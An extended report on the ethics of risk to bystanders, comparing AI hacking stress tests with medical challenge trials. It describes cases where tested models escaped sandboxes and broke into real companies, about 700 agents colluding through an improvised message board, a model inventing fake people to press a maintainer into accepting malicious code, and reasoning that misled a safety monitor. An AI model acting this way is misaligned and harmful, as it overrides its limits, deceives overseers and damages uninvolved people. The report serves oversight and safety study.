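# Acceptable Risk to Bystanders in Stress-Testing AI Systems

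## Stress tests, challenge trials and the people outside them

A stress test of an AI system tries to bring out the system's most dangerous ability or behaviour. AI developers run stress tests on their own models, and governments and specialist contractors run them too, mostly to find out what a model could do if someone misused it. The tests can themselves cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing that year broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the exercise. Medical researchers have faced a similar problem for much longer. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease, and a volunteer may infect someone who never agreed to take that risk. Research ethicists have argued for years about how much risk to such bystanders is acceptable, and the same question now arises for AI.

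### How a stress test works

One kind of stress test is a hacking exercise called capture the flag. Testers set up a few simulated computers, hide a short piece of text (the flag) where the model has no permission to look, and tell the model to find it. The model then works alone over many steps. It might list the programs on the first machine, pick out one with a known weakness, use it to get in, and search the files on the next machine. The model passes if it returns the right text, which a script can check. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the format extensively because it suits many skills and levels of difficulty, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In a July 2026 AISI exercise, which OpenAI (2026) described in a notice on tests by outside partners, models had to break through three connected simulated environments to reach the last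 flag.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has, since the model's text is worthless in itself.

Models on sale are trained to refuse plainly harmful requests, and separate filters look for dangerous activity and block it. Testers often switch these safeguards off so that they can measure what the model is able to do. With the safeguards on, the model in the hacking exercise might refuse at the first step, and the testers would learn only that the safeguards held that day against that wording. They also need to know how good the model is at hacking, because safeguards do fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently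 gave bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, a flaw that nobody found until after the release. A similar flaw in a model's cyber filters would be far more serious if the model were a very good hacker than if it were a poor one.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and removing safeguards is one way to do it. Testers also try many wordings of the task, train the model further on similar problems, and give it tools such as internet access. AISI wants developers to provide two versions of each model: the one that will go on sale and a "helpful only" version not trained to refuse requests. Testing both shows what the model can do and how much of that the safeguards prevent.

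Even then, the result shows only the least a model can do. Finding the flag shows that a model has the ability, but a model that misses it may either lack the ability or have needed different wording or a different tool. AISI conceded that it was a long way from eliciting everything a determined attacker could. Testers therefore have a reason to raise the intensity of a test, meaning how far it goes in eliciting a dangerous ability and how close it comes to real conditions. AISI has described three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, a week or two of manual work if those find something worrying, and then several weeks of probing by experts.

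When a model's safeguards are off, testers can protect outsiders by using an isolated test environment, or sandbox. It should have no connection to real outside systems, so that the model attacks only dummy targets. OpenAI ran its cyber tests in a sandbox from which models could install software packages through an internal server and, in theory, reach nothing else. Testers also use the word for weaker arrangements. In the July 2026 exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the sandbox kept the models out of the institute's own systems but gave them access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it. Sealing a test completely can make it less realistic. As CSIS accepts, safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce a military system or a real crisis, and a model that does badly in an artificial setting may do better in a natural one.

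### Challenge trials

A challenge trial, also called a controlled human infection study, deliberately infects consenting volunteers. The method goes back to Edward Jenner, who tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, by Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, lists malaria, influenza, typhoid and cholera among the diseases it has helped researchers understand. Researchers have also used it to study Covid-19. More proposals for challenge trials are likely in future emergencies, so the World Health Organization has issued guidance on them, *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*.

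The alternative to a challenge trial is to wait for people to catch the disease on their own. Researchers vaccinate half of a group, give the other half a dummy injection, send everyone home and count the infections in each half. Most of these people will not be exposed to the germ during the study, so the group has to be huge. Jamrozik, in *Key Criteria for the ethical acceptability of Covid-19 human challenge studies*, estimated that a Covid-19 field trial would need more than 10,000 people and take months to years, depending on how fast the virus was spreading locally.

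In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose every participant to the germ at a known dose and time, so a few dozen people can be enough. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Toomey, Adams-Phipps and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 55 volunteers per challenge trial, compared with 1,262 for all trials of treatments and other interventions in that registry. Doctors can also observe participants in the days before symptoms start, which they would otherwise nearly always miss. A small challenge trial showed the efficacy of Vaxchora, the first cholera vaccine approved in the United States, according to *A Systematic Review of Human Challenge Trials, Designs, and Safety* (Adams-Phipps, Toomey and colleagues, 2022).

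That review is also the best evidence on how the volunteers have fared. It covers 308 studies with 15,046 participants from 1980 to 2021. Adams-Phipps and colleagues found 24 participants with serious adverse events, a category that includes death, hospital admission, lasting disability and other important medical events. They found no deaths or permanent damage. Several of the 24 had bad vomiting or diarrhoea, and a few had more alarming conditions, such as inflammation of the heart muscle.

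This record is good but incomplete. About a third of the studies gave no data on serious events. In the rest, 23 of 10,016 volunteers (0.2%) had one; the 24th case came from a study that infected people a second time. Toomey and colleagues later found registry entries for five serious events that the matching journal articles had left out. Symptoms that the researchers graded severe were far more common, affecting somewhere between 5.6% and 15.8% of volunteers in the studies that graded them, though most did not count as serious events. 1Day Sooner, a charity that campaigns for challenge trials, funded the review. The absence of deaths among 15,046 people does not prove that the risk of death is zero. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths in a group that size.

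The record also covers only volunteers, whom researchers screen for good health and treat if they fall ill. Adams-Phipps and colleagues did not count people outside the trials who caught an infection from a participant, though they report that some studies took precautions to protect outsiders, such as isolating volunteers or excluding people who handle food for a living.

### The people outside

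A bystander is a person or organisation that a test or study puts at risk without their participation or consent. In a challenge trial, this might be a volunteer's partner, or anyone who shares a bus with a volunteer who went home too early. In an AI stress test, it might be the owner of a website or a programmer who maintains free software.

External risk is the chance and severity of harm to bystanders from a whole test, rather than from a single attempt. The distinction matters for AI because attempts are easy to repeat. The July 2026 exercise at AISI took 122 runs. If, as an illustration, each run of such an exercise independently had a 1% chance of harming somebody outside, the chance of at least one such harm would be 1 − 0.99¹²², or about 71%.

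An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve research on people. One standard boards use is minimal risk. Under the main American rules, set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a study carries minimal risk if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* gives the example of taking a small blood sample from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a check-up.

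Social value is the benefit society can expect from what a study or test will reveal, and it is easy to overstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* points out that a single study rarely settles whether a treatment works, and that most studies are useful only in combination with many others. The same is true of stress tests. A result may lead a developer to repair a filter or postpone a release, or nobody may act on it.

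After sitting on an expert panel about challenge trials, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) complained in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* that research regulation deals poorly with both bystander risk and social value. Steel (2026) observes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that American rules set no specific limit on the risk a study may impose on people outside it, and do not require their consent.

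### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Most research on a danger studies one that already exists. In a challenge trial or a stress test, researchers create the danger on purpose, such as an infectious volunteer or a model without its safeguards, to learn how to guard against it. They depend on containment to keep it from getting out. For challenge trials, *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* recommends strict infection control and, in some cases, keeping volunteers on a ward for as long as they might be contagious. Several malaria trials have taken place in cities that have no malaria-carrying mosquitoes. A sandbox serves the same purpose for a model. Tight containment has drawbacks in both fields, since it can keep volunteers isolated for days and make AI tests less realistic.

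*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) made an earlier comparison with medicine. It compared training dangerously capable models for research to "gain-of-function" work in virology, where scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous. That comparison fits tests in which testers train a model further to make it more dangerous. The challenge trial is a closer match for tests in which they only remove the filters from an existing model, because it also normally uses a hazard that already existed.

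The most important difference is that a pathogen does not choose targets, while a model under test works towards a goal and may try any route its situation offers, including routes the testers never thought of. In the case OpenAI disclosed, the model got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about. Malaria, by contrast, needs a mosquito however the trial turns out, so researchers can look for a city without the mosquito, where blood donation is almost the only remaining concern. A quarantine that held influenza last year will very probably hold it this year, but testers can be much less confident that a sandbox that held last year's model will hold this year's.

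AI stress tests also often have no human volunteer. In a challenge trial, the volunteer usually faces the most risk, so precautions taken for the volunteer, such as using a weakened strain, tend to protect outsiders too. Having a volunteer is also what requires the study to go before an ethics board. In a hacking exercise, the model is the only participant, so every person the exercise could hurt is a bystander. Some AI tests do have human participants, such as AISI's studies measuring how much a model helps people with a task.

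The kind of harm also differs. An infection causes physical harm, whereas a model that escapes a hacking exercise is more likely to cause data theft, a broken website or cleanup costs, and the victim may be a company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most research ethics guidelines tell reviewers to count economic and social risks as well as physical ones. But those guidelines cover participants, and it isn't obvious how to apply a standard based on daily life and routine examinations to a company's customer database. Money can often make up for a financial loss, but not for a death. However, some of the computers a model might reach are in hospitals, where disruption could endanger patients.

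The tester may also be the model's developer, which has a product to sell and so has reasons to want a particular result, and to want it before launch. AISI cites freedom from such conflicts as an argument for outside testing. Medical trials can involve similar conflicts. Of the 46 registered and published challenge trials that Toomey and colleagues examined, 23 were sponsored by private organisations, a category that includes non-profits. The two fields differ more in who must approve a test. A drug company normally needs an ethics board's approval before it infects anyone, while an AI developer can often start a stress test on its own authority.

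### The question and the rival answers

Views differ on how much risk a stress test may impose on people outside it, given what society can expect to learn. The near-zero standard permits virtually no risk to bystanders without their knowledge or consent. On the ratio account, the permissible risk rises with the expected benefit of the research. Those who put consent first would allow a risk only if the bystanders, or a community that can speak for them, had agreed to it. Others ask whether the risk is fair to each individual bystander, however large the total benefit. Some hold that certain tests are too dangerous to run, whatever they might reveal.

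## How AI stress tests have harmed bystanders

In 2026, four AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) and AISI, the British government institute, each disclosed that a model under test had acted against real companies or people outside the test. Most of the known harm is to data and computer systems, but some of the data belonged to private individuals.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, one of them an internal research model it never meant to release. It ran many copies at once, and each copy, called an agent, worked on its own hacking task. Between Saturday, July 11, and Monday, July 13, agents took control of part of Hugging Face's live service.

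According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own commands on 41 production workers (machines that process datasets for the live site) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took internal credentials and some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and copied some private material into public areas of the site.

The incident could have done more harm. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* said that whenever an agent called for a destructive operation on the company's cloud systems, it asked for a dry run, which simulates the operation without carrying it out.

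Hugging Face's staff still had to work around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The company also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised users to change their access tokens. Commercial AI models refused much of the work of analysing the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead.

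The agents used four accounts on four other services. They took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from it. Modal's own platform was unharmed. From July 9 to July 13, the agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account belonging to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no sign of damage to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of that account. The agents only read data with the remaining two accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

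OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued until July 4, when the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal server. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that server. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the public internet on July 8.

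It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for not fixing the unknown flaw that let the models out that time, but the decisions of June 27 and July 7 are harder to defend. By July 7 OpenAI had good evidence that these models would attack the systems around them when a task was hard, and it started running them again after two days of repairs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

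OpenAI was also slow to learn what had happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to examine the test, and on July 20 they matched credentials in the agents' files to ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and made a public announcement on July 21.

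Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices without pay. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents took part even though their written reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their task. The review covered the agents' conduct but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, so it doesn't settle why people at OpenAI let the testing continue, which a bystander might most want to know.

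### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside contractor. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

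In one exercise the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real one. Anthropic reported in July that in these runs the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live business data. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic found that in one of the four runs the model had downloaded the email addresses of all the service's users, collected their chat histories and deleted a user's account. The model recorded 433 users in its working notes. These people had no connection with AI testing, and their data was at risk only because the two names were so similar.

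In the second incident, a model published malicious software on the public registry where most Python programmers get their code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to check it, but ordinary users could have installed it too. One of the firms leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database.

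The third incident began when a model lost contact with its assigned target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, but stopped after recognising that the company was real. In July Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring. Anthropic then replayed the same moment many times, and the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays, so the company would probably have fared worse on most other occasions.

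Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken administrator control of a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. The exercise had become impossible, and the model had tried to quit, but the command to quit did not work, and it tried seven more times. Anthropic found this case in August while gathering records for METR, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found nothing else as severe.

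In its September assessment, Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had false information about where they were. It now concluded that the models were reckless and had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real. Closing the open connection would solve the problem if that were the only fault, but a reckless model may harm bystanders through another gap. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

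### The British institute, Meta and Google

AISI found that agents used the open internet to act against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs of its July exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers, one of whom became suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment.

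AISI found no real-world harm, although it noted that some actions had a limited effect outside the tests. That finding seems a little generous, because a maintainer had to fend off fake people created in a government test, and being deceived and having your time wasted are harms, if small ones. AISI also admits that in several cases only an alert human stopped the agent from succeeding. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It plans an outside review with METR.

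Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers the Meta case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) covers the Google case. Because five testers were involved, the problem is hard to attribute to one careless laboratory. AISI described its own decisions to allow open internet access and disable filters as common practice in the field.

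### How long the victims waited

| Tests | When the models acted | When the tester found out | When the tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By September |
| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub, the site hosting the project, by August 4 |

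AISI responded by far the fastest. Its security team noticed odd traffic on the morning of July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour. But the agents had been active since July 25, and the team found the traffic through general network monitoring because nobody was watching the test as it ran.

Anthropic began calling its three victims in July. It reached two, and neither had noticed the break-in. A company that doesn't know about a break-in cannot change its passwords, warn its customers or complain. Hugging Face caught its intruder because it had good monitoring and people to act on it. Many smaller firms have neither, so a tester that waits for complaints will hear about only a fraction of the harm it does.

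Efforts to repair the harm have mostly consisted of technical help. Anthropic offered to work with the organisations it had reached, and AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and told the users the agents had contacted. OpenAI reported the software flaws to the software's maker, which also helps the maker's other customers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted more, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and for the details of the attack to be made available for study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

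### What rate the record implies

Anthropic's July review gives the best starting point for estimating the risk, because it covers a large and exact number of runs. Six of the 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. If every run independently carried that risk, a programme of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of breaking into at least one outside system, and a programme as large as the one Anthropic reviewed would almost certainly do so.

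The rate of 4 per 100,000 is an unreliable estimate of the next run's risk because the six runs were not independent. Four of them attacked the same company because of the same coincidence of names, and all six took place in environments from one contractor that had wrongly left internet access open. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about 2 per 100,000. Even if the incidents were independent, three are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000.

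The risk also varies widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection and the rest were sealed. The risk would then have been 1 in 100 in those 600 runs and close to zero in the others, and no run would have had a risk of 4 per 100,000. AISI's exercise, where every run had internet access, also suggests that the risk is concentrated in runs with open connections. Agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs (8%), nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's average. For Mythos 5 alone, it was 9 of 43 runs (21%). The two organizations' figures are not strictly comparable, because AISI counted attempts, most of which failed, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

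The arithmetic doesn't work at all for the OpenAI case, because each agent could build on what another had discovered. Wijk and colleagues report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents from July 8 and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which is at least 0.7% even if the total was close to 100,000. But there were no attackers until an agent found a way into Hugging Face, and within a day or so there were hundreds.

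A laboratory that wanted a reassuring number could also divide by a larger total. Seven runs in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million. Most of those transcripts have little to do with hacking tests, so this rate is almost useless for estimating the risk of running such a test.

The count of harmful runs is a minimum. Anthropic's first search missed one incident in four, and others may have gone undetected. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors over the record of the malicious software incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning repeatedly and falsely described everything as simulated, which misled the monitor, also an AI model. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic says it is working to make the monitor harder to fool.

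The rate could rise or fall as models improve. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, so better training may lower the rate. But a stronger model can get through barriers that would have stopped a weaker one, and can do more damage once it is through.

The risk also depends on the choice of tasks. About 22% of the tasks in OpenAI's hacking test were ones that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work. Making the tasks harder or giving the model more time makes a test riskier than the one that produced the old figures.

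### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a laboratory fixes every fault it knows of, then runs its tests again and harms nobody. Under a statistical rule called the rule of three, after n independent runs without harm, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n.

If each run has a probability p of harming someone, the chance that all n runs are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is very close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n harmless runs would therefore occur less than 5% of the time.

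After 300 clean runs, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. AISI's 122 runs without resulting harm are consistent with a rate as high as 2.5%. If all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs had been clean, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 2 per 100,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one incident occurs.

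A large laboratory might manage three million runs, but they would all have to use the same kind of model in the same kind of test, with a reliable way of noticing harm. Models change every few months. The runs would also have to be independent, and runs that share a sandbox are not. A laboratory that reaches three million by making 100,000 clean runs in each of 30 environments has still examined only 30 environments. If the main danger is a badly configured environment, the rule of three should use n = 30, and up to 10% of environments built the same way could still be faulty.

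Counting clean runs of a whole test is therefore a poor way to show that it is very safe, and testing each barrier separately is more practical. If a model has to get past two barriers to reach an outsider, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together once in a million. Supporting that claim takes only about 3,000 clean attempts on each barrier. This calculation requires the failures to be independent, but a model skilled enough to pass the first barrier is more likely than average to pass the second, and one configuration mistake can disable both.

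### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic paused its cyber tests in July and admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the layers it then added. An automatic monitor now checks tests in real time. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into stronger isolation.

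Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to certain practices. Tests have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each test. Before the real test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a failure harms nobody. They must also check that each task is possible and tell the model which systems are off limits. Anthropic has since resumed both internal and external tests.

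Anthropic's own experiments give some idea of how well these measures might work. Reminding the model of its limits helps, but the effect fades quickly. When researchers replayed the malicious software incident and reminded the model which systems were off limits, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Letting the model give up looks more promising and would take very little effort. When researchers replayed the third incident and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time, within four steps of losing its target. Anthropic also found that its new real-time monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, though it already knew what that behaviour looked like.

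AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding real-time monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and it is auditing past tests for harm it may have missed.

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20 and shut down the research model behind most of the attack. It also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when run with the software and instructions of its commercial products. Testers usually leave these out when measuring a model's full ability.

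In August OpenAI said it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training runs of one kind remained on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It applied its strictest controls to cyber work and to its Astra models, which it thought might reach a critical level of hacking ability. Many tests and training runs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

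These changes did not stop a research model from gaining limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It set out further measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. The company requires safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

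OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In July the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first Hugging Face machine to administrator control of several groups of machines, so a halt that fast could have prevented most of the damage, but only if someone had ordered it in time. On June 27 staff saw an alert and let the run continue, and in July eleven days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the alert that made OpenAI investigate.

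## The view that risk to bystanders must be near zero

The near-zero standard caps risk to bystanders at the same level no matter how much society would gain from a study or test. Its best-known use came in 2017, when a panel of ethicists and doctors advised against a trial that would have infected volunteers with the Zika virus, which spreads through mosquito bites and sex.

### The case for a fixed ceiling

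Researchers screen the volunteers in a challenge trial, explain the danger to them and treat them if they fall ill, and anyone who finds the risk too high can refuse to take part. A volunteer's partner has none of these protections, however much the trial benefits society. A pregnant woman whose partner came home infected would be no better able to protect her fetus if the trial led to an excellent vaccine.

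The people who want to run a study are also usually the ones who estimate its benefit. If the permissible risk rises with the expected benefit, optimistic researchers may impose more risk than cautious ones, and so may an AI developer that exaggerates what a test will reveal. A fixed ceiling on risk removes the incentive to exaggerate the benefit, although researchers can still understate the risk.

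Defenders of strict limits also appeal to public trust. People react especially badly to risks that others impose on them, and one baby harmed by a trial its mother had never heard of could stop many other trials. This is a good reason to be strict, but it is still an argument about benefits, since it counts the future research that a scandal would prevent. It doesn't show that the ceiling on risk should stay fixed when the stakes are high enough.

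### The Zika panel

Zika is mild in most adults, and many never notice it. The main danger is to fetuses. A registry of more than 400 infected pregnant women in the United States and its territories found birth defects in 6% of cases, and in 11% when the woman was infected in the first three months of pregnancy. A Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42%.

In 2016, during a Zika epidemic in the Americas, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the US Army's Walter Reed institute received a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the virus to study a vaccine. They asked an independent panel whether such a trial could be ethical, and on what conditions. The panel met experts that December and reported in February 2017.

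In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (2017), Shah, Kimmelman and the rest of the panel concluded that risks to bystanders would be reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to near zero, because bystanders generally "cannot know about, protect themselves from, or consent to risks". For example, a male volunteer might leave the trial feeling well and infect a partner who did not know that he was infectious or that she was pregnant. A mosquito might also carry the virus from him to a neighbour.

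The panel also argued from precedent. In malaria and dengue trials, researchers can isolate volunteers until they test negative, which brings the risk to bystanders close to zero, so the panel wanted the same for Zika trials. This argument is weak on its own, because it shows that some trials can meet the standard, but that doesn't mean every trial must.

For Zika, nobody knew how long isolation would have to last. Researchers had found the virus's genetic material in semen about six months after symptoms, and one woman had caught Zika from her partner at least 34 days after his infection. Most challenge trials confine people for ten days at most. The virus had also passed between a father and son in Utah by an unknown route. Shah and colleagues wanted better evidence before anyone infected volunteers. They especially wanted more studies that tried to grow the virus from body fluids, because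 the usual test detects genetic material even if the virus can no longer infect anyone.

They also suggested enrolling only women. The virus harms pregnancies, and a female volunteer can agree to use contraception and take pregnancy tests, while a male volunteer's partner may know nothing about the trial. Enrolling only women would leave the decision about the most serious risk largely to the person who might become pregnant.

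The panel concluded that a Zika challenge trial could be ethical in principle but would be premature, partly because of the risk to bystanders. The benefit was also doubtful, because the panel had found no sign that funders or drug companies would wait for the results before starting field trials. A panel that simply weighed the risk against the benefit might well have given the same advice, so the case is not a clean test of the near-zero standard.

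### The investigators' reply

Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University who later led the Zika trial, thought the danger was manageable. In an IRB Advisor interview, *Researcher* (2017), she said that more than 40,000 Zika cases in travellers had led to only about 40 sexual transmissions, or roughly one in 1,000. She would take the virus from someone with a very mild case, inject a very low dose and keep volunteers in an inpatient unit for about two weeks. Volunteers in her dengue trials had 300 to 400 virus particles per millilitre, which she said was too few for mosquitoes to transmit. People ill with dengue have 10,000 to a million.

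Durbin's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose researchers infected 20 volunteers and took no precautions. At one transmission per 1,000 infections, the expected number of sexual transmissions is 0.02. If one in 20 of the infected partners was pregnant, and 6% of those pregnancies led to a birth defect, the chance that the trial would cause a birth defect in this way is about 1 in 17,000. With the Brazilian figure of 42%, it is about 1 in 2,400. Isolation and contraception should make the risk much lower.

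But the figure of one in 1,000 is uncertain. Most people with Zika have no symptoms, so many infected partners would never have seen a doctor, and the true rate could be well above that. Doctors also miss infections in travellers, which could make the true rate lower. The comparison with dengue is less reassuring than it looks, because dengue doesn't spread through sex. A low level of virus in the blood may stop mosquitoes from spreading Zika without making semen safe. Durbin herself shared the panel's complaint that there was little good data on how long people shed live virus.

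Two investigators reacted angrily in the press, and one said the panel had "slammed the door on progress". Panel members Franklin Miller and Anne Lyerly answered them in The Hastings Center's *Navigating Ethics Review of Human Infection Trials With Zika*. They wrote that the panel had no authority to decide whether a trial went ahead, and that its doubts about the benefit reflected the research under way in February 2017, which could change.

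### The trial that followed

Later research suggested that people with Zika can usually pass it on for about a month, far less than the six months the panel had feared. The epidemic also faded. From 2018 Brazil reported between 15,000 and 31,000 cases a year, too few for a large field trial, according to *Peculiarities of Zika Immunity and Vaccine Development*. The panel had said that difficulty running field trials would be the best reason to run a challenge trial.

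Durbin's team enrolled its first volunteer in Baltimore in February 2022, five years after the panel's report, and at first enrolled only women. The trial's registry record, reproduced in Syfrah's *NCT05123222* (2021), lists the other precautions. The team excluded anyone who was pregnant, breastfeeding or planning a pregnancy. Women who could become pregnant had to use effective contraception for eight weeks. All volunteers had to use barrier contraception, women for 56 days after the injection and men for 90.

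Healio's *Researchers infect women with Zika virus to help find a vaccine* (2023) gives the first results. Of 28 women, 20 received one of two strains of the virus and eight received a placebo. All 20 became infected, had mild illness, and stayed in hospital until they were free of the virus, which took 9 to 16 days according to Freethink's *Why 20 women were just deliberately exposed to Zika*. All but one of the infected women had a rash, and 65% had joint pain.

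The team then began infecting men, keeping them as inpatients while it measured how long the virus in their semen stayed infectious. A later meeting report, *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, describes both strains as well tolerated in women and men, though researchers were still analyzing viral shedding. US regulators and the World Health Organization judged the method safe and scientifically important, according to Reuters' *Scientists infect volunteers with Zika in hunt for vaccines, treatments*. In a follow-on study, listed in Syfrah's *NCT06805487*, researchers are using one of the strains to test whether a dengue vaccine also protects against Zika.

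Healio mentions no infection outside the hospital. But even if none of the 20 infected women passed on the virus, the rule of three would still allow a transmission rate as high as 15%. The better evidence of safety is that the team kept every infected woman in hospital until the virus had gone.

### Risks of the size met in daily life

The panel did not put a number on "near zero". The ordinary-life standard is more definite and usually looser. It allows risks no greater than those people meet in daily life. A study passes if it adds no more to a bystander's risk of death than a car ride would, even if researchers could easily have removed the risk.

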